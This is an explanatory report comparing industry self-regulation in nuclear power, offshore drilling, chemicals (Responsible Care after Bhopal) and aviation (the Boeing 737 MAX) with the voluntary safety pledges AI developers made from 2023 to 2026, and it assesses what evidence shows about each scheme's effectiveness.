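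*Changing Business as Usual* also explains why INPO would be hard to copy in the drilling industry. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling companies move between sites and keep adopting new technology. Drilling companies also range from global oil companies to small independents. They feared that inspectors borrowed from competitors would learn their secrets, and that safety agreements might expose them to antitrust claims. The commission therefore wanted an institute separate from the lobby. It also recommended requiring companies that take new leases to join the institute or accept audits, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023).

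The American Petroleum Institute and other industry trade groups set up a weaker body, the Center for Offshore Safety, with voluntary membership. In 2016 the National Academies were still calling for an independent organization without a lobbying role, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016). The center's director replied in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016) that it already ran several of the recommended programmes and would "love for everybody to be a member." By 2022 its members accounted for about 75 percent of the hours worked offshore (World Oil, 2022).

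Safety improved unevenly after 2010. World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking* summarises a later National Academies review, which listed a new government safety agency and compulsory safety management systems among the main advances. The industry also paid for equipment to cap a leaking well. Even after a disaster on this scale, the companies were not willing to give an independent body the access that INPO has.

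### What AI developers share with reactor owners

Frontier AI has some of the conditions that made INPO possible. There are fewer frontier developers than there were nuclear utilities in 2010, so their chief executives could meet as a group. Regulators also lack the developers' technical knowledge. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on every developer, which gives careful developers a reason to worry about careless ones.

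In other respects AI is closer to offshore oil. The technology changes quickly, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn commercially valuable information. INPO removes the plant's name from a lesson before sharing it, but this would not help if the lesson revealed how to build a better model. Customers can also switch AI companies after an accident, whereas most electricity customers could not switch suppliers, so a developer might gain from a rival's smaller failures. INPO also covers only one country. After Chernobyl, the world's reactor operators founded a sister body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, but its members were not racing each other for military or economic dominance.

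Safety is also profitable more often at a nuclear plant than in AI development. An INPO executive whom Camacho quotes estimates that even a simple scram (an emergency reactor shutdown) costs about $10 million, so an operator saves money by preventing one. An AI developer that tests a model for another three months loses sales and may never learn that the testing prevented an accident.

The greatest difference between nuclear power and AI is that a regulator backs up nuclear peer review. A reactor cannot run without a federal licence, while American developers have been able to train AI models without one. Philadelphia Electric resisted pressure from its peers for years, even though it had no rival to overtake, and gave way only after the NRC closed its plant. An AI developer that hopes for a lasting lead would have more reason to resist.

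## Chemicals: the Responsible Care programme after Bhopal

Chemical companies also organised themselves after a disaster, but for years their scheme had no outside inspectors and no regulator backing it. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a gas that killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide controlled the plant, but the public blamed the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

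The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (since 2000 the American Chemistry Council), responded at the end of the 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions by 2000.

The American programme had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions), workers' health, distribution, the safe use of products, and emergency planning with the local community. They prescribed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper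 in its offices.

Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, only a consultant saw the individual reports at first. In 1996 the association began to give a committee of its board the names of the slowest members, so that board members and staff could urge them on. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes. It says it never has, although some companies reportedly resigned under pressure.

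The association had reason to be lenient with its members, because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other, and a trade body depends on fees from members who are free to leave. Cunningham (1994) already warned in *Policing Pollution* that the programme had collective-action problems.

Critics also tested whether members kept their promise to be open. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 members' plants with nine questions about their safety and environmental policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information that the programme required.

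### Who joined, and how fast they improved

King and Lenox could test the programme because American law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases whether or not they belonged to it. They collected figures for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because the members were large companies, they owned about a third of the plants.

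Pounds of waste are a poor measure of harm, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. A pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They therefore compared a member that made synthetic fibres with other fibre makers of similar size.

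Members worked in dirtier branches of the industry than non-members, and they also polluted more than similar companies in the same branch. King and Lenox connect this with adverse selection, which in insurance means that the people who most expect to fall ill are the most eager to buy cover. If customers and judges can see whether a company belongs to Responsible Care but not how clean it is, membership is most valuable to a company with a bad record, because it makes that company look like the careful ones. After an accident, the company can also tell a court that it followed accepted practice. If the association cannot turn such companies away, outsiders can learn little about a company's safety from its membership.

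Part of this pattern arose because the companies that belonged in 1990 had mostly joined the association for other reasons, such as lobbying, and then had to accept the codes. But companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out, as adverse selection predicts. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving in response.

A company outside the association could free-ride by enjoying the industry's improved reputation without adopting the codes, and a member could do so by signing its annual report and spending nothing. Some companies still had reason to make an effort, such as DuPont, which was so large that it would gain from a better public image of the industry even if others contributed little.

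King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. In their main comparison, members improved more slowly, by a small but statistically significant amount. The gap was no longer significant when they looked only at changes within each company, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during those years. So the evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' progress is stronger than the evidence that it slowed their progress.

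After 1990, the average yearly improvement in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 among members. This may be because the programme turned public attention towards companies outside it, or because members had reported their emissions more fully from the start and so looked dirtier than they were.

### Pollution rose while accidents fell

Comparing members with non-members can mislead when companies choose whether to join. A company might join because its pollution is hard to reduce, and the programme would then get the blame for a problem it did not cause. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at a given plant. They used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001.

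An earlier version of the paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to Dow Chemical, and joining would bring all of Dow's plants into the programme. But that pressure would not directly cause Dow to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana changes when pressure elsewhere pushes Dow to join, the programme is the likely cause.

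By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. In the earlier version, which had fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, the estimated effect ranged from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. Neither version supports the idea that the programme cut pollution substantially.

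The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, then studied accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* counted 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. To account for companies choosing whether to join, the study used the share of each company's pollution that the law would soon force it to cut anyway. A company with a high share was more likely to join because it could promise to reduce pollution at little extra cost, but cutting pollution would not itself prevent accidents such as falls or explosions. The table shows accidents per 100 plants in a year.

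| Kind of accident | Non-members, recorded | Members, recorded | Members, estimated with the programme | Members, estimated without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 4.31 |
| Leaks, fires, explosions and breaches related to the codes | 0.74 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 6.70 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

Members had more accidents than non-members. The 69 percent reduction that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report is relative to the model's estimate of the accident rate at the same plants without the programme. That estimate, 4.31, is almost four times the rate at non-members' plants. The corresponding estimate in the second row, 6.70, is even harder to believe, because those accidents are a subset of all serious accidents and so cannot be more common.

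The main effect is also statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. When the two economists instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30 percent. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant benefit. Perhaps the programme helped only its early members, or other companies caught up. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents in its first decade, but likely far fewer than the headline figure implies.

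Both results can be true, because the studies measured different things. An explosion is expensive for the company that suffers it, through damaged equipment, legal claims and insurance, and better management can make one less likely without much investment. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign the annual report and face their peers at regional meetings, which may have made them focus on a danger they already had reason to avoid. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and many of the reported chemicals were legal to release, so a company that reduced its releases bore the cost while its neighbours got most of the benefit.

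In game theory terms, a promise to prevent explosions was close to self-committing, while a promise to cut pollution left companies in a prisoner's dilemma. Membership could even weaken the motive to cut pollution if it satisfied critics. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies once the programme existed. The programme therefore protected the industry's reputation in years when members' emissions fell no faster than non-members'. Nuclear operators inspected each other because they feared that a rival's accident would hurt them too, but Responsible Care reduced that fear among chemical companies.

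### Auditors who checked the paperwork

The association first tried optional reviews in the mid-1990s. A team of industry managers and outsiders visited a company and checked that it had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents. The team did not check whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who saw it. By July 2000, about half of the members had gone through a review, according to Nash.

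By 2002 regulation covered much of what the programme did, and outside support for it was fading. The association decided to require certification by independent auditors. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to new research by Lenox by saying that a modern management system had already replaced the old codes. King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in improving the programme. From 2005, auditors visited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

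This reform supplied what critics had said was missing, but two studies found no discernible effect on emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants with those from other plants before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants. A likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, so a company with high emissions could pass if it had a procedure for setting and reviewing targets.

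The association now reports better results, with falling environmental impact and a better worker safety rate than in American manufacturing as a whole (Montes de Oca, 2024, *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before*). The members supplied these figures themselves, and comparing members with all manufacturers is a poor way to judge what the programme adds. But according to the American Chemistry Council, members now publicly report their process-safety incidents every year, which is more than they disclosed in the 1990s.

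### Compulsory disclosure and safety rules

Congress had responded to Bhopal with a 1986 law that created the Toxics Release Inventory. Since 1987, factories that have at least ten employees and handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals have had to report their releases each year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the figures. The law requires only this disclosure and does not limit the releases.

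The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 percent in the decade that King and Lenox studied. Mandatory disclosure can explain only part of that fall, because new limits on air pollution and more efficient production also contributed. Members and non-members of Responsible Care all had to report their emissions, so there is no group of non-reporting plants to compare them with. Plants also estimate their own releases, and a company can improve its figures by switching to a chemical that does not have to be reported.

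Stock prices give better evidence that publication itself mattered. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell most then cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Disclosure seems to have worked by exposing individual companies, whereas the Responsible Care label did not distinguish good performers from bad ones.

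Binding rules on accidents followed in 1992, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, began to require plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, train their staff and investigate near misses. The Environmental Protection Agency added a similar rule in 1996 to protect people living nearby. Studies of Responsible Care cannot show how many accidents these rules prevented, because the rules applied to both members and non-members. The rules did not prevent the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which investigators attributed partly to cost-cutting by senior managers.

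Evidence on OSHA's inspections suggests that the effect of a binding rule depends on its enforcement. Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff estimated that an inspection that ended in a penalty reduced serious injuries at a factory by about 19 percent in the early 1980s, but by a negligible 1 percent between 1992 and 1998. Their estimates cover ordinary injuries across all manufacturing, so they are weak evidence about rare explosions.

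Responsible Care may also have weakened enforcement. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned OSHA inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are not triggered by recent accidents or complaints, so a good recent record does not easily explain the difference. Inspectors may have treated membership as a sign of safety, even though dirtier companies had been more likely to be members.

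### What unaudited promises are worth

The first lesson of Responsible Care for AI is that signing a safety pledge is weak evidence that a company is careful if nobody can stop careless companies from signing. Governments would be unwise to supervise companies less closely because they have signed, as American safety inspectors seem to have done.

A developer that promises to "maintain a process" for assessing dangerous capabilities can keep that promise, and even pass an audit, while releasing a dangerous model. Outsiders can check a promise more easily if it specifies a test, a threshold and what the developer will do if a model crosses that threshold.

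AI developers are still likely to keep some voluntary promises. A developer bears much of the loss if its most valuable model is stolen, so talks about security could work, as the chemical industry's meetings on accidents may have. Delaying a release to protect the public is more like cutting legal pollution, because the developer bears the loss while others benefit.

Judging such promises from AI developers by counting disasters would take too long. Even with nearly 24,000 yearly observations of chemical plants, economists could barely detect an effect of Responsible Care on accidents, and there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. The alternative is to measure something that, like emissions, occurs continually, such as the staff and computing power devoted to safety or the weeks of testing before each release. These figures would be useful for comparison only if every developer,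 including those that had signed nothing, had to publish them in the same form.

Chemical distributors, a neighbouring industry, did find a way to discipline themselves without the state. They set up their own version of Responsible Care in 1991 and later made outside inspections compulsory. Their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to submit their policies to an outside reviewer, and later nine more for refusing on-site checks. It could be strict because chemical manufacturers, whose products the distributors sold, were already demanding inspections and could switch to other distributors. Large companies and governments that buy AI services could make similar demands, although they would mostly look for faults that hurt the buyer.

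## Aviation: shared safety data and the Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft maker cannot sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it, whereas a chemical company could sell its products without taking Responsible Care seriously. Airlines and manufacturers also share safety information voluntarily within this system, and flying has become very safe. But two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, even though the model had gone through the whole certification process.

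The law requires three approvals. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate allows the company to build it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. The manufacturer has to show that it meets the standards, and the FAA has to satisfy itself that it does. A company that modifies an old model can apply for an amended type certificate, and the FAA then concentrates on the changes.

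The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some checks to manufacturers' employees, who stay on the company's payroll while they act for the regulator. Other countries do the same. Delegation is meant to leave routine matters to the people who know the aircraft best, so that the FAA can study new or critical features. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

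### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA, explains that the crash investigation led the FAA to set up a national system for confidential reports. The system opened in April 1976 and has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the flight-training website Boldmethod.

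A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who makes or sees a mistake can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and publishes what it learns. The FAA may not use a report to penalise the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it still waives the penalty for a pilot who broke the rule unintentionally, has had no violation in the past five years and reported it to NASA within ten days. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* applies these conditions to drone operators too.

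The FAA gives up little by granting immunity, because it would otherwise never have heard of most of the mistakes. AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to get this protection. But immunity appeals only to people who could otherwise lose a licence, so this voluntary system depends on a binding one. Because people choose what to report, the number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how common it is.

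Airlines use data from flight recorders to find some of the mistakes that nobody reports. In one programme that the FAA (2022) describes, airlines analyse trends in these data and let the FAA inspect the results. The FAA's *AC 120-66C* explains that the agency also forgoes enforcement against a company that discloses its own violation and promptly corrects it.

Rival airlines have good reasons to share what they learn about safety. They fly the same models into the same airports, so one airline's near miss can alert the others to a danger they also face. Each airline also sees too few incidents to recognise every pattern alone. A crash can make passengers afraid of flying in general, much as the accident at Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear utility. An airline also loses no customers by telling a competitor that the instructions for an airport are confusing.

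### An 83 percent fall in risk

After two disastrous crashes in 1996, a White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore set a goal in February 1997 of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) recounts that manufacturers and airlines were already forming their own safety coalition. Government and industry soon combined their efforts in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST).

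An overview by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team lists Boeing and its main rival, Airbus, as members, along with airlines, pilots' unions, NASA and the FAA. The delegate from the engine maker General Electric also represents two of its competitors, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce. The members study the causes of accidents, agree on which precautions matter most, and check whether they work.

The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. The original goal was to reduce fatal accidents, which is a slightly different measure. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in more than 90 million flights.

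Nobody has worked out how much of this is due to CAST. The NHTSA (2016), the American road safety agency, credits the team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". For example, the FAA required airliners to carry better terrain warning systems by 2005, which helped to prevent crashes like the one in 1974. All the large American airlines benefited from the team's work, so there is no comparison group. The goal also followed an unusually bad year, so some improvement was likely anyway. CAST probably sped up the adoption of useful precautions, but the 83 percent is an upper limit on its contribution.

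The FAA also puts some pressure on airlines to take CAST's advice seriously. Its inspectors ask airlines whether they have considered the risks that the team identified, and can increase surveillance of an airline that hasn't.

Shared data help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that the FAA had data from before the collision showing 85 dangerously close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in little more than three years.

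### How the 737 MAX got through

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with new engines expected to use up to 15 percent less fuel. Boeing was considering designing a new aircraft to replace its 737. American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, but in the spring of 2011 its head reportedly telephoned Boeing's chief executive to say that the airline was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Within months Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

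Boeing also promised airlines that pilots who flew the existing 737 wouldn't need simulator training for the MAX. In its contract with Southwest Airlines, it agreed to reduce the price of each plane by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so Boeing could have lost nearly $400 million on one customer.

The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was pointing too high. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so one broken sensor could trigger it.

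The House committee's investigators reconstructed how Boeing handled the risk:

- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
- In June 2013 Boeing staff decided to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that if they called it new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".
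- In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS that also worked at low speeds. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about some of this. One agreed to the plan to play down MCAS. At least four knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules did not require them to. Others raised concerns about the single sensor and about repeated activations, but only inside Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded reported "undue pressure".

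Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. It delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised what to do, and the crew cut power to the motor that was moving the tail. The captain recorded the warnings he had seen, but not how the crew had solved the problem. The next day another crew flew the same plane without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia after another false sensor reading, killing 157.

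### Did the rules fail, or did Boeing break them?

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had complied with the regulations. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general largely agreed that they had followed the established process, but found that the process had left the FAA with a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. FAA guidance did not deal properly with new technology in old designs, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash.

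Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, and its language is harsher than the inspector general's. A panel of experts appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation in January 2020 and doubted that treating the MAX as a wholly new aircraft would have made it safer. Delegation was in use throughout the decades when flying became so safe, so it can't be dangerous in every form. The investigations show that it went wrong when the delegated staff answered to managers who were trying to beat a competitor, and the FAA had no other way to learn what those staff knew.

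Boeing did break one rule. Every MAX was supposed to have an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but on more than 80 percent of the planes it did not work. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned a fix for 2020. It did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash, by which time it had delivered about 200 planes with the fault. The FAA had still not penalised Boeing for this when the committee reported in September 2020.

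Earlier penalties had been small. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of FAA investigations and promised to improve its procedures. The credit-rating agency Moody's later estimated that the company made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the fine was about equal to the profit on one plane. The crashes and the grounding had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, but even a loss of that size can't deter managers who don't expect an accident.

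### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the act repealed parts of an October 2018 law, enacted weeks before the first crash, that had required the FAA to make full use of delegation. The table lists some of the new provisions beside the problems they address, based on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), Crowell & Moring's *Omnibus Bill Brings Changes to Aircraft Certification System* and the Office of Senator Cantwell's *Aircraft Certification, Safety and, Accountability*.

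| Problem with the 737 MAX | Change in the law |
|---|---|
| The FAA had little say over which Boeing employees acted for it | The FAA must approve each appointment made since January 2022 |
| Delegated staff felt pressure and kept concerns inside the company | Supervisors who interfere face fines, and nobody may forbid staff to talk to the FAA |
| Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly | The FAA must examine assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the checks that rely on them |
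| The FAA was short of specialists | Congress authorised $27 million a year to recruit and keep them |
| Managers ignored workers' warnings | Manufacturers must have a safety management system with confidential reporting |

The law also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing's largest MAX, the MAX 10, wasn't ready in time, and its chief executive suggested that Boeing might cancel the plane. Boeing's lobbying led Congress to lift the deadline, but Congress required other safety improvements on every MAX in return. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reported in October that the plane's approval, after years of delay, had triggered new requirements for the whole fleet.

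On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as it climbed after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Four bolts should have held the panel in place, but Manufacturing Dive reported that workers at Boeing's factory had removed them during a repair and apparently never put them back. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* attributed the accident to the company's management of its workers. It also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" faults in how the company handled removed parts.

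This accident is only a partial test of the 2020 law, because the law was mainly about how the FAA approves designs and the bolts were a production problem. The investigators also criticised Boeing's safety management system, which was still voluntary in January 2024. The FAA did not issue the rule making such systems compulsory until April, more than three years after Congress had asked for it. The accident is therefore better evidence of how long a regulator can take to put the law's requirements into force than of whether they work.

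The FAA's response was tougher than in 2015. It limited production of the MAX to 38 planes a month (Michigan Public, 2025). At the profit Moody's had estimated, every ten planes Boeing couldn't build would cost it at least $120 million, ten times the 2015 payment. The limit had less effect at first, because a strike and Boeing's own quality problems kept output below 38 for much of 2024.

The FAA had also taken back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes in 2019, and for the larger 787 in 2022. It fully restored that power in July 2026, after an eight-month safety review described in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026). In November, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from a new production line and speed up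 output.

### What a rule needs when companies are in a hurry

The FAA had strong legal powers throughout the MAX's development, but it lacked the knowledge to use them well. It first analyzed MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash. A regulator needs experts who can run their own tests and who don't depend on the company for their pay or promotion. This independence is the main difference between Boeing's delegated employees and the embedded evaluators whom some AI companies have begun to admit. The experts also need to be willing to question the rules. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, the FAA's draft review again found that MCAS complied with them.

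Expert staff also need time and support. Unions warned in February 2017 that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was concentrating on the company's certification needs and had few resources for oversight. Four years later, the inspector general found the agency still struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Congress authorised $27 million a year, roughly Boeing's profit on two MAX planes. But more staff would not have solved everything, because FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists, as they did over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

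The third requirement is the power to delay a product and the willingness to use it. In an analysis after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the Ethiopian crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did. Airlines fly in many countries, so a manufacturer with too much influence over one regulator still has to satisfy the others. AI could have a similar safeguard if regulators in several large markets could each stop a release.

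### Where AI models differ from aircraft

An airliner endangers the public only when it flies, so certifying it before it carries passengers is early enough. But an AI model can cause harm while it is still inside the company developing it, through theft or an accident during testing, so a check just before release may come too late.

The FAA can also compare a design with standards based on a century of accidents. Even so, the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds turned out to be badly wrong. Advanced AI has no comparable record, and there is no agreement on what a developer would have to do to prove that a model is safe. When a plane crashes, investigators can usually recover its recorders and find the cause, but the harm from an AI model may be spread across millions of users, with nothing to show that a single fault caused it.

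Aviation-style certification would also be too slow for AI. The FAA took five years to certify the MAX after Boeing applied in January 2012. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a review ended, and developers usually change their models after release. Regulators would instead need to approve a developer's methods and check them continually, which is closer to how the FAA supervises Boeing's factories than to how it approves a single design.

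Boeing's managers concealed a dangerous system to stay on schedule and avoid triggering a discount clause, although the company had no permanent lead over its competitors at stake. An AI developer that hopes for such a lead has a stronger motive to hide bad news from a regulator.

Confidential reporting would be easier to copy. Engineers at rival AI companies could report near misses to a neutral body, which would remove names and commercial secrets before sharing the lessons. But pilots report their mistakes partly because doing so can protect them from punishment by the FAA. A promise of immunity would not give AI developers the same incentive where no law penalises unsafe tests or undisclosed failures.

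## AI company pledges from 2023 to mid-2026

When AI developers began making public safety promises in 2023, they had no regulator like the FAA that could hold back a release. Three sets of promises mattered most.

| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, later 16 | 4 at first, 6 from May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 |
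| Main promises | Test models, guard them against theft, report what they can do, label AI-generated images and sound | Share safety practices and, from March 2025, information on threats | Publish a safety framework, and neither build nor release a model whose risks exceed its limits |
| Means of checking | None | None outside the membership | Each company's own public reports |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

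Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first White House commitments in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company that was behind could release its next model without breaking a promise. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House extended the text to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Some of the promises called for outside oversight, but PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

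Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, in the same month. Amazon and Meta joined later. Members did not sign an agreement to share safety information until March 2025 (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). It covers flaws such as jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information without breaching antitrust law and that the Forum planned a trial with other frontier developers, but it gave no figures. The agreement is the closest AI equivalent to the airlines' pooled safety data. It probably works for a similar reason, since a company gives up little by warning a rival about a trick that may work on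 both their models.

The Seoul commitments went furthest. The signatories, including China's Zhipu, France's Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework by early 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and could change its approach if it publicly explained why. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

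There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep such pledges. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a report that three of the four had not yet done so by late April 2024.

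### Scoring the signatories

Wang and colleagues checked how far the 16 signatories had kept their promises to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

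OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13 percent. The average score was 53 percent.

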